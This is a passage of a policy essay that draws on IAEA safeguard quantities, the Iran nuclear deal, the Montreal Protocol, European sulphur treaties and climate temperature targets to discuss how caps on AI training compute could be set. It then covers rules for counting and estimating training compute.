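Meanwhile the government is distributing the fuel. In July 2026 it made a third round of allocations, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small Air Force reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). The congressional auditor, GAO, found in August that supply might not meet demand in the near term. The public argument has also continued. In April Breakthrough Journal's *Five “Pro-Nuclear But” Myths* listed the claim that such fuels significantly increase proliferation risk among its five myths,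 though it described each as having "a grain of truth".

Delay makes the existing limit harder to change, because every reactor that a company designs for 19.75 percent fuel makes a limit of 10 or 12 percent more expensive to adopt. Kemp and colleagues say the industry therefore needs an answer soon.

### What the significant quantity means

IAEA inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so they plan their work around a "significant quantity". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent.

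The significant quantity determines how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect, and other goals determine how soon. It is neither a cap nor a trigger in the sense used for AI thresholds, and a country may legally own far more than 8 kilograms of plutonium if it lets the IAEA inspect it. Where the IAEA lacks stronger inspection rights, it aims to detect a loss within a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, and within a year for indirect-use material, which includes uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. If the enrichment of fresh fuel rises from 19.75 to 20 percent, inspectors therefore have to be able to detect a loss one third as large in one twelfth of the time. The physical difference is tiny, which helps explain why reactor designers stop just short of 20 percent.

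The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". This amount allows for material lost during processing and is not presented as the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is wrong to describe the significant quantity as the amount needed for one weapon, as people often do.

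The wording resembles the "cannot rule out" rules that AI companies have used. Read literally, it implies a low number, since the IAEA should be able to exclude the possibility of a weapon for any smaller amount. Critics say the IAEA's numbers are too high to meet that standard. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites an earlier report that recommended lowering the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

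The strongest defense of the existing numbers is that inspections can still catch smaller losses. A system that can reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms will sometimes detect the loss of 4. But occasional detection provides much less assurance than the definition seems to offer, and a government that wanted to cheat could divert an amount small enough that detection would be unlikely.

### Where the amounts came from

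The 1977 cable proposed the same amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the IAEA uses today. Shea and Smith say the proposals came mainly from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and were not based on any formal study or analysis. Nobody had rigorously checked whether they were consistent with each other. When Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff suggested writing a report to support them, the other agencies thought there was too little time, because they wanted an official position before talks in Europe later that month.

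The cable also proposed reliability goals for inspections. If a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium went missing, inspectors should have a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting the loss within a year. Their chance of wrongly concluding that a country had diverted material should be 1 to 5 percent. At a 5 percent rate, inspectors who reached a separate conclusion about each of 100 honest facilities every year would make about five false accusations a year. The staff warned that some combinations of the two goals might be "virtually impossible" to achieve.

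More generally, the staff disagreed with the cable about whether a goal should reflect what inspectors could do. According to the cable, the IAEA should not relax its goals merely to match current abilities, because the shortfall would show how much more money and research the agency needed. The staff thought goals should at least be achievable by some known means within a reasonable time. They doubted that inspectors could meet the proposed goals across a country with a nuclear industry as large as America's. They also feared that people would interpret a goal of 8 kilograms as permission to lose 7.

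The IAEA's advisory group recommended its values in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. Cochran notes that they were not requirements. The provisional amounts are still in use almost half a century later. Inspections have been less frequent than the timing goals implied, as the staff feared they might be. Cochran attributed this in 2005 to limited resources and resistance from member countries.

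### Why the amounts do not change

Moore gives a practical reason for not changing the amounts. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the figure for plutonium from 8 to 4 kilograms would mean visiting about twice as often.

Suppose, for example, that a country could remove at most 1 kilogram a month from a facility without anyone noticing until the next inspection. To catch a loss of 8 kilograms, inspectors would have to come at least every eight months. They would have to come every four months to catch a loss of 4 kilograms, and every month if the 8-kilogram figure were cut eightfold to 1 kilogram.

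The IAEA is chronically short of money, and its member countries would have to pay for the extra visits, so Moore describes any change to the amounts as politically charged. The cost of inspection therefore keeps the number in place, even though it is defined only in terms of whether a weapon is possible. Readers who know the definition but not the budget will think that inspections offer more protection than they do. An AI agreement could avoid this by publishing both an estimate of the danger point and the limit that inspectors can afford to enforce, and by stating openly that the cost of monitoring is the reason for any gap between them.

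### The Iran agreement and a year's warning

Negotiators can instead start with a purpose and calculate the limits that would achieve it. The clearest example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear program, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The United States wanted Iran to need at least 12 months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon if it broke the agreement, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. The Obama administration estimated that, before the agreement, Iran would have needed two to three months.

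This "breakout time" depends on how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) a country has, how well they work, and how much partly enriched uranium it already has. The negotiators could therefore loosen one limit if they tightened another. Iran agreed to keep about 6,100 of its 19,000 centrifuges and to enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It also agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and to reduce its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 percent, to 300 kilograms.

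By simple proportion, removing two-thirds of the centrifuges would triple the breakout time to between six and nine months. The rest of the year of warning had to come from reducing the uranium stock. If Iran had kept more uranium, it would have had to keep fewer centrifuges to preserve the same warning time.

The calculation still depended on judgment. Officials had to decide that a year was long enough and assume how much material a weapon requires. Analysts commonly used the IAEA's 25 kilograms, so doubts about that figure also applied to their estimates of breakout time. If a country needed only half as much material, it would need about half the time. Practical convenience also mattered. The limit of 5,060 looks precise because it was the number of machines in 30 existing groups, which Iran could leave connected as they were.

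The one-year warning was also temporary. The main limits on centrifuges were to last 10 years, and those on enrichment and the uranium stockpile 15. President Barack Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero by the 13th year or so, as Iran installed better centrifuges. Supporters thought a decade or more of delay was worth having, while opponents thought the agreement only postponed the danger and gave it legal approval.

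The agreement did not last long enough to settle the argument. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, the United Nations restored its sanctions in September, and Iran declared in October that the agreement no longer bound it. The limits failed because governments abandoned them, so their collapse is little evidence of whether the calculation was sound.

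The same method could produce a limit on AI computing. Suppose negotiators estimate the danger point at 10^26 FLOP and want a year's warning if a country starts a forbidden training run on declared chips. The cluster may then perform at most

10^26 / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

which is the rated speed of about 3,200 H100s. If the danger point is 10^25, the limit is about 320. The answer is only as good as the estimate of the danger point, but unlike a bare number it can be recalculated when that estimate changes.

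Existing models would complicate the calculation, as Iran's stock of uranium did. If a developer already had a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and could continue the run, it would have only a tenth of the work left, and a year's warning would shrink to about five weeks. To keep the full year, the agreement would have to restrict further training of existing models or allow only a tenth as many chips.

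## Percentage cuts and temperature limits in environmental treaties

Environmental negotiators have also had to set limits before anyone could say how much pollution was too much. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer began with a percentage cut that governments negotiated, then tightened as evidence came in. For sulphur, European governments first agreed on a flat percentage cut and later calculated how much soils and lakes could bear. The climate agreements limit the rise in global temperature, which is more closely tied to the harm than emissions are, and let each country choose its own cuts.

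### Opening positions on ozone

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift up there, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

The claim that CFCs deplete the ozone layer was still a theory when treaty talks opened in December 1986. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. The few ground-level readings of ultraviolet radiation had fallen. British scientists had reported a seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers considered it an anomaly because it did not fit their models. Benedick, the chief American negotiator,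 had reason to stress the treaty's boldness, but on this point his account makes the case for acting look weaker.

The table lists the main proposals, which come from two United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) reports: *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986) and *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987).

| Date | Proposed by | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | United States | A freeze at about current levels, then cuts in stages of perhaps as much as 95% |
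| December 1986 | European Community | A limit on production, possibly at 1986 levels, and a review |
| December 1986 | Canada | A limit on total world emissions, divided among countries by a formula |
| April 1987 | Mostafa Tolba, head of UNEP | A freeze in 1990, then cuts of 20 percentage points every two years, reaching zero by 2000 |
| April 1987 | European Community | A freeze, an automatic cut of 20%, then reviews every four years |
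| April 1987 | Switzerland | An immediate freeze, then a cut of 50% within five years |

Canada's proposal was the only one that based its limits on harm. Governments would first decide on a safe level of world emissions, with advice from a scientific group that could revise it. They would then divide the total among countries, weighting national income at 75 percent and population at 25 percent. Several experts liked the idea in principle but thought it impractical, because nobody could measure emissions directly and years might pass between making a chemical and its escape from an old refrigerator. Canada replied that CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that the delay hardly matters. An expert from a developing country objected that the formula favored rich countries.

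Basing percentage cuts on each country's own past level meant that governments did not have to agree on a safe total or on how to divide it. But such cuts reward the countries that polluted most in the base year. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and some of its agencies wanted credit for that. President Reagan decided not to ask for it after the State Department warned that the request would stalemate the talks.

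### Nine scenarios in Würzburg

Tolba worried that disagreement among scientists would become an excuse for doing nothing. At an earlier session, Europeans and Americans had presented very different predictions of ozone loss. UNEP therefore invited the main modeling groups to Würzburg, West Germany, on April 9 and 10, 1987, and had each run the same nine scenarios, from mild to severe limits on CFCs.

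The models' results were very similar, in most cases differing by less than the margin of error in any one model. Three weeks later, Tolba told the negotiators that nobody could now oppose regulation on the ground that scientists disagreed. Much of the earlier disagreement had apparently come from different assumptions about future emissions. Some of that dispute continued in Geneva, where an American official thought the Würzburg scenarios understated growth in developing countries and European industry representatives also questioned the growth rates. Japan complained that it had not been invited to Würzburg.

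The comparison gave governments a common tool for judging proposals, but it did not establish how large the cut should be. The models predicted that a true worldwide freeze on the main CFCs would keep ozone loss below 2 percent by 2050. On that evidence, a government could reasonably have questioned the need to go beyond a freeze.

Agreement among models also doesn't show that they are right. None of the Würzburg models could reproduce the Antarctic ozone hole, because they all lacked the chemistry on ice particles in polar clouds. Forecasts of AI capabilities could also agree without being right, since many rely on similar scaling laws and benchmarks. A comparison like the one in Würzburg would still help AI negotiators find out how much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about future compute or algorithmic progress.

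### How the cut reached 50 percent

By the end of April the negotiators had a draft with a firm cut of 20 percent and, in brackets, a further cut of 30 percent. The European Community had said openly that it preferred 20 percent because this was the strictest limit that the largest possible number of countries could accept, and that a stricter one would be pointless if major producers refused to sign.

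The American government was divided over the second step. According to the National Security Archive (2024), which published the internal documents, the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued that a treaty with only a 20 percent cut would be in some ways "worse than no treaty at all", because people would think governments had done enough. The Interior Department led the opposition to the second step. The Senate had passed a resolution urging an automatic cut of 50 percent.

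The President's Council of Economic Advisers, at first skeptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would together prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Raising the cut to 50 percent would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also seemed worth its cost. These figures were less exact than they look, because the underlying EPA estimates ran to 2165 and relied on models of ozone loss that nobody had yet measured outside Antarctica. The advisers also evaluated only the steps already in the draft, so their analysis supported a 50 percent cut over a 20 percent cut but didn't show that 50 was better than 40 or 80.

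In June the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, sent Reagan a list of options. One would have required a majority vote before the second cut took effect. Another, which Reagan chose, made the cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. This raised the share of votes opponents needed to block the cut from half to two-thirds. Governments that disagreed about the science could therefore accept the same size of cut and argue about whether it should take effect by default.

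Robert Reinstein, who represented the United States in negotiating the text of the article on cuts, described the final bargaining in an oral history published by ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. He recalled that Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over the year and the percentage, and that the two numbers "went into the blanks" in the article. Reinstein's memory for dates is less reliable, since he placed the 50 percent cut in 1992.

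The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) freezes consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels, then cuts it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. The 50 percent cut was the sum of a step that Europe would accept and a second step that the United States wanted. It was easy to explain and well below the 95 percent cut that the United States first proposed, but no one derived it from the amount of chlorine that the ozone layer can bear.

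Negotiators also had to decide which quantity to cut. Europe, which exported about 40 percent of what it made, wanted to limit only production. European companies could then have supplied their home market by exporting less, while countries that relied on imports went short. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out that the treaty should limit both production and consumption. Neither had permission to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to propose it.

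Exemptions made the real cut smaller than 50 percent. Developing countries could delay their cuts for ten years as long as they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. Producers elsewhere could exceed their limits by up to 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries. The Soviet Union could finish factories it was already building. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council put the net reduction at only 35 percent in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Rowland told the same newspaper that the world soon needed a 95 percent cut.

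### Harm that was only "likely"

The Montreal Protocol's preamble says that emissions of certain substances can significantly deplete the ozone layer "in a manner that is likely to result in adverse effects". It calls the cuts "precautionary measures" and sets the ultimate objective of eliminating the emissions "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge". A government that considered the ozone-depletion theory probable but unproved could sign this without claiming more than it believed.

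West Germany had given the clearest argument for acting on a likelihood of harm. In April it conceded that nobody had strictly established that CFC emissions damaged human health. But it argued that because the chemicals act so slowly, proof would probably come too late for an effective response. This argument for precaution rests on a specific delay, whose length scientists can estimate.

Many supporters of an AI cap would not call catastrophe "likely". Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent could not honestly sign a preamble that used the word, but could sign one that referred to a serious possibility. That wording is closer to American law at the time, which since 1977 had let the EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health.

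### What the evidence did to the number

About two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists flying over Antarctica announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that ozone had also thinned over populated regions. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* gives the loss between 1969 and 1986 as 1.7 to 3 percent over latitudes that include much of the United States, Europe and Japan. The Würzburg models had predicted a loss of less than 2 percent by 2050 under a freeze. That prediction was a global average, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but part of the world had already lost about as much by 1986.

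The Antarctic results also suggested a danger point at about 2 parts per billion of chlorine. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to reach that point with no visible effect on ozone, so monitoring ozone alone would not have revealed a problem. Above that level, the seasonal collapse began. Satellites had recorded the collapse, but their software rejected readings far below what the models allowed.

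Once scientists had a target of 2 parts per billion, they could show that a 50 percent cut was much too small. The reason is that CFCs accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the atmosphere contains 3 parts per billion of chlorine, that nature removes 1 percent of it each year, and that emissions add 0.08. The level then rises by

0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05 parts per billion a year.

Halving emissions reduces the increase to 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, so chlorine still rises, but more slowly. Holding it at 3 would require a 62.5 percent cut. Lowering it to 2 and keeping it there would eventually require a 75 percent cut, and the decline would take many decades. The real outlook was worse, because emissions outside the treaty were growing. Talbot reports an estimate that even with full compliance worldwide, chlorine would reach 9 parts per billion by 2050 under the 1987 limits.

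In September 1988, before the treaty had entered into force, the head of the EPA called for a complete phase-out, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

### Changing the cut without a new treaty

The negotiators had expected to be wrong. Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to reassess the cuts in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Under Article 2, the parties can then change the size and timing of the cuts by a faster procedure than a treaty amendment:

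1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

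The parties to the Montreal Protocol needed amendments to add new chemicals to the 1987 list, which omitted carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two widely used solvents that also destroy ozone. An amendment usually binds only the countries that ratify it. Ratification can take years, and the most reluctant countries can stay out.

The parties first used the fast procedure in London, less than three years after the protocol was signed, to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of the five CFCs by 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) dates the adjustments to June 29, 1990 and their entry into force to March 7, 1991, about eight months later. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the phase-out date forward to 1996 for industrial countries, and the United Nations' *Montreal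 Protocol Handbook* records that this change bound all parties from September 22, 1993.

An amendment agreed in London changed how parties to the Montreal Protocol vote on adjustments to its cuts. It dropped the condition about consumption, which had given the largest users a veto. According to the text on UNEP's website, an adjustment then needed a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of both the developing countries and the other parties. Developing countries would probably not have accepted binding votes if a few rich countries could control the result.

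Tightening the limits was easier because companies found substitutes sooner and more cheaply than anyone had predicted. Benedick and Reinstein credit the treaty for making clear to industry that the market for CFCs would shrink. Their view is plausible, though both men helped write the treaty. American producers had accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986, before talks began, and some were already working on alternatives. Governments were more cautious where no substitute was ready. The Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* recommended only a freeze on halons, which destroy ozone more effectively than CFCs, because the armed forces needed them to fight fires. The 1987 treaty froze halons but did not cut them.

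### A flat 30 percent cut in sulphur

European negotiators took a different approach to sulphur, replacing a bargained percentage with a calculation. Coal and oil power stations release sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry hundreds of kilometers before it falls as acid rain. By the early 1980s scientists knew that sulphur from other countries was helping to kill fish in Scandinavian lakes. They could not say how large a cut would save a given lake, and they disagreed about how much damage acid rain was doing to forests.

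In 1983, the Nordic countries proposed a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions. Ten countries, including Canada and West Germany, committed to it in Ottawa in March 1984. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 then required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing its borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993.

The figure looked serious, but many governments could reach it with measures they already planned, such as replacing coal with nuclear power. It was not an estimate of what lakes needed. Britain refused to sign, calling both the percentage and the base year arbitrary. British emissions had fallen during the 1970s, and a 1980 base year gave no credit for that. Some American agencies made much the same complaint about CFCs.

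A flat cut also treated all sulphur alike. A ton that fell on southern Europe's lime-rich soil, which neutralizes acid, counted as much as one that fell on the thin soils over granite in southern Norway. Governments could therefore comply while spending money where it did little good.

All the parties met the target, and by 1993 they had together cut their emissions by more than half. This suggests that the 30 percent target was easy for many of them to meet. Their success is weak evidence that the protocol caused the reductions, because cheap natural gas, national laws and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe also lowered emissions.

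### Calculating what an ecosystem can bear

The second sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo in June 1994, started from critical loads. A critical load is the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without significant harm to its sensitive parts, as far as anyone knows at the time.

To calculate one, scientists first chose something to protect, such as trout or tree roots, and the chemical condition at which it starts to suffer. They then estimated how fast the local rock releases minerals that neutralize acid. In simplified form, for a lake,

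critical load = supply of neutralizing minerals − the amount that must reach the lake to keep fish alive.

Chemists measure both the acid-neutralizing capacity that rock supplies and the amount that fish need in milliequivalents. If the rock supplies 50 milliequivalents per square meter a year and the fish need 10, the land can neutralize 40 milliequivalents of acid. Each milliequivalent corresponds to 16 milligrams of sulphur, so the land can neutralize the acid from 0.64 grams of sulphur per square meter a year.

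Scientists repeated such calculations across Europe, which they divided into squares 150 kilometers wide. Each square contained many lakes and forests with different critical loads, so they used the value that would protect 95 percent of its sensitive area. One model estimated how much of each country's sulphur landed in each square. Another, built at a research institute in Austria, searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would meet a given target everywhere. A country whose emissions fell on sensitive land, or which could cut them cheaply, would have to cut more.

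The calculation behind this number included judgments as well as estimates of harm. Protecting 95 percent of the area means accepting damage to the other 5 percent. For forests, scientists commonly set the limit at the point where soil water holds equal amounts of useful minerals and dissolved aluminium, which harms roots. This ratio of 1 rests largely on laboratory experiments with seedlings, and some researchers doubted that it described mature forests. The ratio is still a round number, but it is much more informative than a flat 30 percent cut.

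Negotiators found that they could not meet the critical loads everywhere. In the most sensitive areas, deposition would have stayed too high even if every country had installed the best equipment available, and the last reductions were by far the most expensive. They instead aimed to close about 60 percent of the gap between existing deposition and the critical load. If 2.64 grams of sulphur fall each year on the land in the example, the gap is 2 grams. Closing 60 percent of it leaves 1.44 grams, more than twice the critical load of 0.64 grams.

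The 60 percent figure was another compromise, between cost and protection. Negotiators kept the critical loads in an annex as the long-term aim. They treated closing part of the gap as a step toward those loads and did not describe it as safe. The final commitments also departed from the model's results. Britain, for example, agreed to an 80 percent cut but had until 2010 to make it.

Later evidence supported further cuts. European sulphur emissions have fallen by more than 80 percent since 1980, and many lakes have recovered, though soils that lost their neutralizing minerals over decades regain them very slowly. As sulphur declined, nitrogen became a larger part of the problem, and in 1999 governments signed a protocol in Gothenburg that covered several pollutants.

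### Where 2°C and 1.5°C came from

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He offered this as a rough first standard and said he was dissatisfied with how he had chosen it. In 1990 a group convened in Stockholm named 2°C as a level above which serious damage to ecosystems would become much more likely.

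Germany's scientific advisory council on global change gave the most explicit derivation of the 2°C limit in 1995. It put the highest global average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages at 16.1°C and added half a degree because modern societies can adapt to some extent. The result, 16.6°C, was 2°C above the council's preindustrial average of 14.6°C. The half degree was a judgment, and so was the premise that the past temperature range marks the boundary of what people can tolerate.

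European Union ministers adopted 2°C as a limit on warming in 1996. A summit in Copenhagen endorsed it in 2009, and governments formally adopted it in Cancún a year later. Small island states, which expected rising seas to make some of their territory uninhabitable, campaigned for 1.5°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Whole and half degrees are easy to remember, but these limits are round only in Celsius. In Fahrenheit they are 3.6 and 2.7 degrees, which negotiators would probably not have chosen.

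Critics have objected both to temperature as the measure and to 2°C as the limit. David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in 2014 that governments should drop the 2°C goal and track several signs of the planet's health, because average surface temperature can stay flat for years while the oceans continue to warm. Reto Knutti and three colleagues wrote in 2016 that no scientific assessment had shown 2°C to be a safe level. In their view, choosing a limit requires a value judgment that science can inform but not make.

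Most defenders of the 2°C limit accept that science alone cannot set it. Damage from warming increases with every tenth of a degree and falls unevenly, so a level that is tolerable for Germany may be ruinous for the Maldives. Scientists can estimate what happens at each level, but governments have to decide how much of it to accept. A United Nations review that ended in 2015 similarly concluded that countries should treat 2°C as a limit to defend, not as a level below which they are safe.

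Much of the evidence for the 1.5°C limit came after governments had adopted it. At their request, the IPCC compared it with the 2°C limit in a 2018 report, which projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. These projections strengthened the case for the lower limit but did not identify a threshold at exactly 1.5°C. The global average temperature for 2024 exceeded 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. This did not formally breach the limit, because scientists assess warming over about two decades, so they may not confirm a breach until years after it happens.

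### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate treaties can tolerate late confirmation because emissions add up slowly. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C. A country that secretly emitted an extra billion tons would warm the world by about 0.00045°C. Other countries could discover the excess afterwards and ask for larger cuts to make up for it.

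A single training run might be dangerous on its own. If the danger point were 10^26 FLOP, a thousand runs of 10^23 FLOP would use as much compute in total as one run at that level, but nothing suggests that they would be as dangerous. A cap therefore has to apply to each run, and one serious violation could defeat its purpose. An accurate figure for the run's compute a year later would help assign blame, but it would not undo any harm the system had caused.

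Partial measures may also achieve less for AI than they did for sulphur. Closing 60 percent of the sulphur gap saved some lakes and reduced the damage to others. Lowering an AI cap may prevent little harm if the new cap is still above the danger point. It could still help if larger systems are more dangerous, or if it gains time while few companies can afford such large training runs.

The Montreal Protocol started with a modest cut and tightened it later, an approach that depended on the first limits being wrong without causing serious harm. The 1987 limits were far too loose, but a few extra years of emissions added only a little to a stock that had built up over decades. The target also stayed fixed once scientists had found it, because two parts per billion of chlorine does the same damage in any year. Algorithmic progress, by contrast, keeps lowering the compute that a dangerous AI system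 requires.

CFCs were also easier to replace than dangerous AI capabilities would be. Their effect on ozone was not what made them useful, so a refrigerator maker lost little by switching to another chemical that cooled as well. An AI system's skill at finding flaws in software makes it both valuable to customers and dangerous to a power grid. A cap on such systems would deprive customers of part of what they want, so companies would have less reason to help negotiators tighten it.

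The comparison with environmental treaties works better for harms that accumulate, such as fraud and disinformation produced by many small models. No single model adds much to the total, officials can measure the damage afterwards, and they can tighten a limit that is too loose before the harm becomes irreversible. But as Puri's results showed, limits on training compute are least able to prevent these harms.

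## Counting compute and allowing for measurement error

A cap on individual training runs can bind only if everyone counts a run in the same way. Otherwise, two honest accountants could put the same project on opposite sides of 10^24 FLOP because one included work that the other left out. Even under identical rules, their totals would differ somewhat because developers usually estimate the number of operations rather than count them.

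### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include detailed rules for counting compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under these rules, a developer deciding whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule that would count only work that updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs specific to the model's current state.

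The table applies both rules to an invented project.

| Work | FLOP | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 × 10^23 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^23 | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 2.5 × 10^23 | Counted | Left out |
| Training the teacher model that generated the data | 8.0 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out |
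| Failed runs and experiments | 3.0 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out |
| Safety tests | 0.5 × 10^23 | Left out | Left out |
| Total | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^23 |

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the project would be illegal under the Commission's rule and legal under the other.

The difference comes entirely from synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues object to counting this compute because synthetic data can be reused, like text written by people, and an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it. They concede that leaving it out conflicts with the preamble to the AI Act. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. Both rules therefore leave out some computation done elsewhere that benefits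 a model.

Counting only the parameter updates would leave a much larger gap. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so this method would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the compute used to play the games, because the positions were useful mainly for training that system.

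Failed runs do not count under either rule if the developer reuses only what it learned from them. If the next run starts from the parameters of an abandoned one, the Commission counts the earlier compute too. Counting this way makes sense for a rule about a finished model's capability. A treaty that also aims to slow algorithmic progress might benefit from a separate limit on experiments, since developers use them to find better methods.

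Compute is harder to count for merged models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission would add these up to get 9 × 10^24. For systems assembled from existing models like this, Erben and colleagues suggest counting only the largest component, which gives 9 × 10^23. They argue that combining models does not necessarily create new abilities, but they admit that their rule could hide compute and might need to change. Under a cap, the Commission's rule could lead to false alarms, while counting only the largest component could miss systems that should be caught.

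An agreement also needs rules for when one developer modifies another's model. In the EU, someone who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute may take on the duties of its provider, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. That rule assigns responsibility, but a cap also requires a running total of the compute used to train and modify the model, carried over from one developer to the next.

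### Numerical precision

Chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, but the Commission counts all operations equally at any precision. Erben and colleagues agree with this approach, because models trained with the same number of operations perform about equally well at 32 and 16 bits. A developer who switches to fewer bits therefore reaches the cap sooner but is not allowed more operations.

Some experimental designs replace most multiplications with simple additions on one-bit values. Erben and colleagues suggest, based on energy use data, that the usual count of 6 operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16 for such a model, making the run look almost 40 times smaller. But an addition that uses little energy is still an operation, so energy use seems a poor basis for a legal count. A treaty could avoid part of the problem by counting integer operations as well as floating-point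 operations, as California's statute does.

### One run, estimated two ways

The Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The architecture-based method is the formula given earlier, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and with about 15.6 trillion tokens the formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A more detailed calculation that includes the extra work of handling long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result was about 6 percent too low. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the developer should count only the active ones.

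The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits. Assume, for illustration, that they ran for 78 days at 40 percent utilization. The total is then

16,384 × (6.74 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

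about 15 percent more than the simple formula gives.

Utilization is the least certain number in this calculation. Erben and colleagues say it usually lies between 20 and 60 percent for language models. Over that range, the same chips running for the same 78 days could have performed between 2.2 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

One of the Commission's examples may contain a large error of this kind. The Commission estimated that an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50 percent utilization. For the architecture-based method to give the same figure, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list. The chips probably achieved much less than half their peak speed, or the hours included other work.

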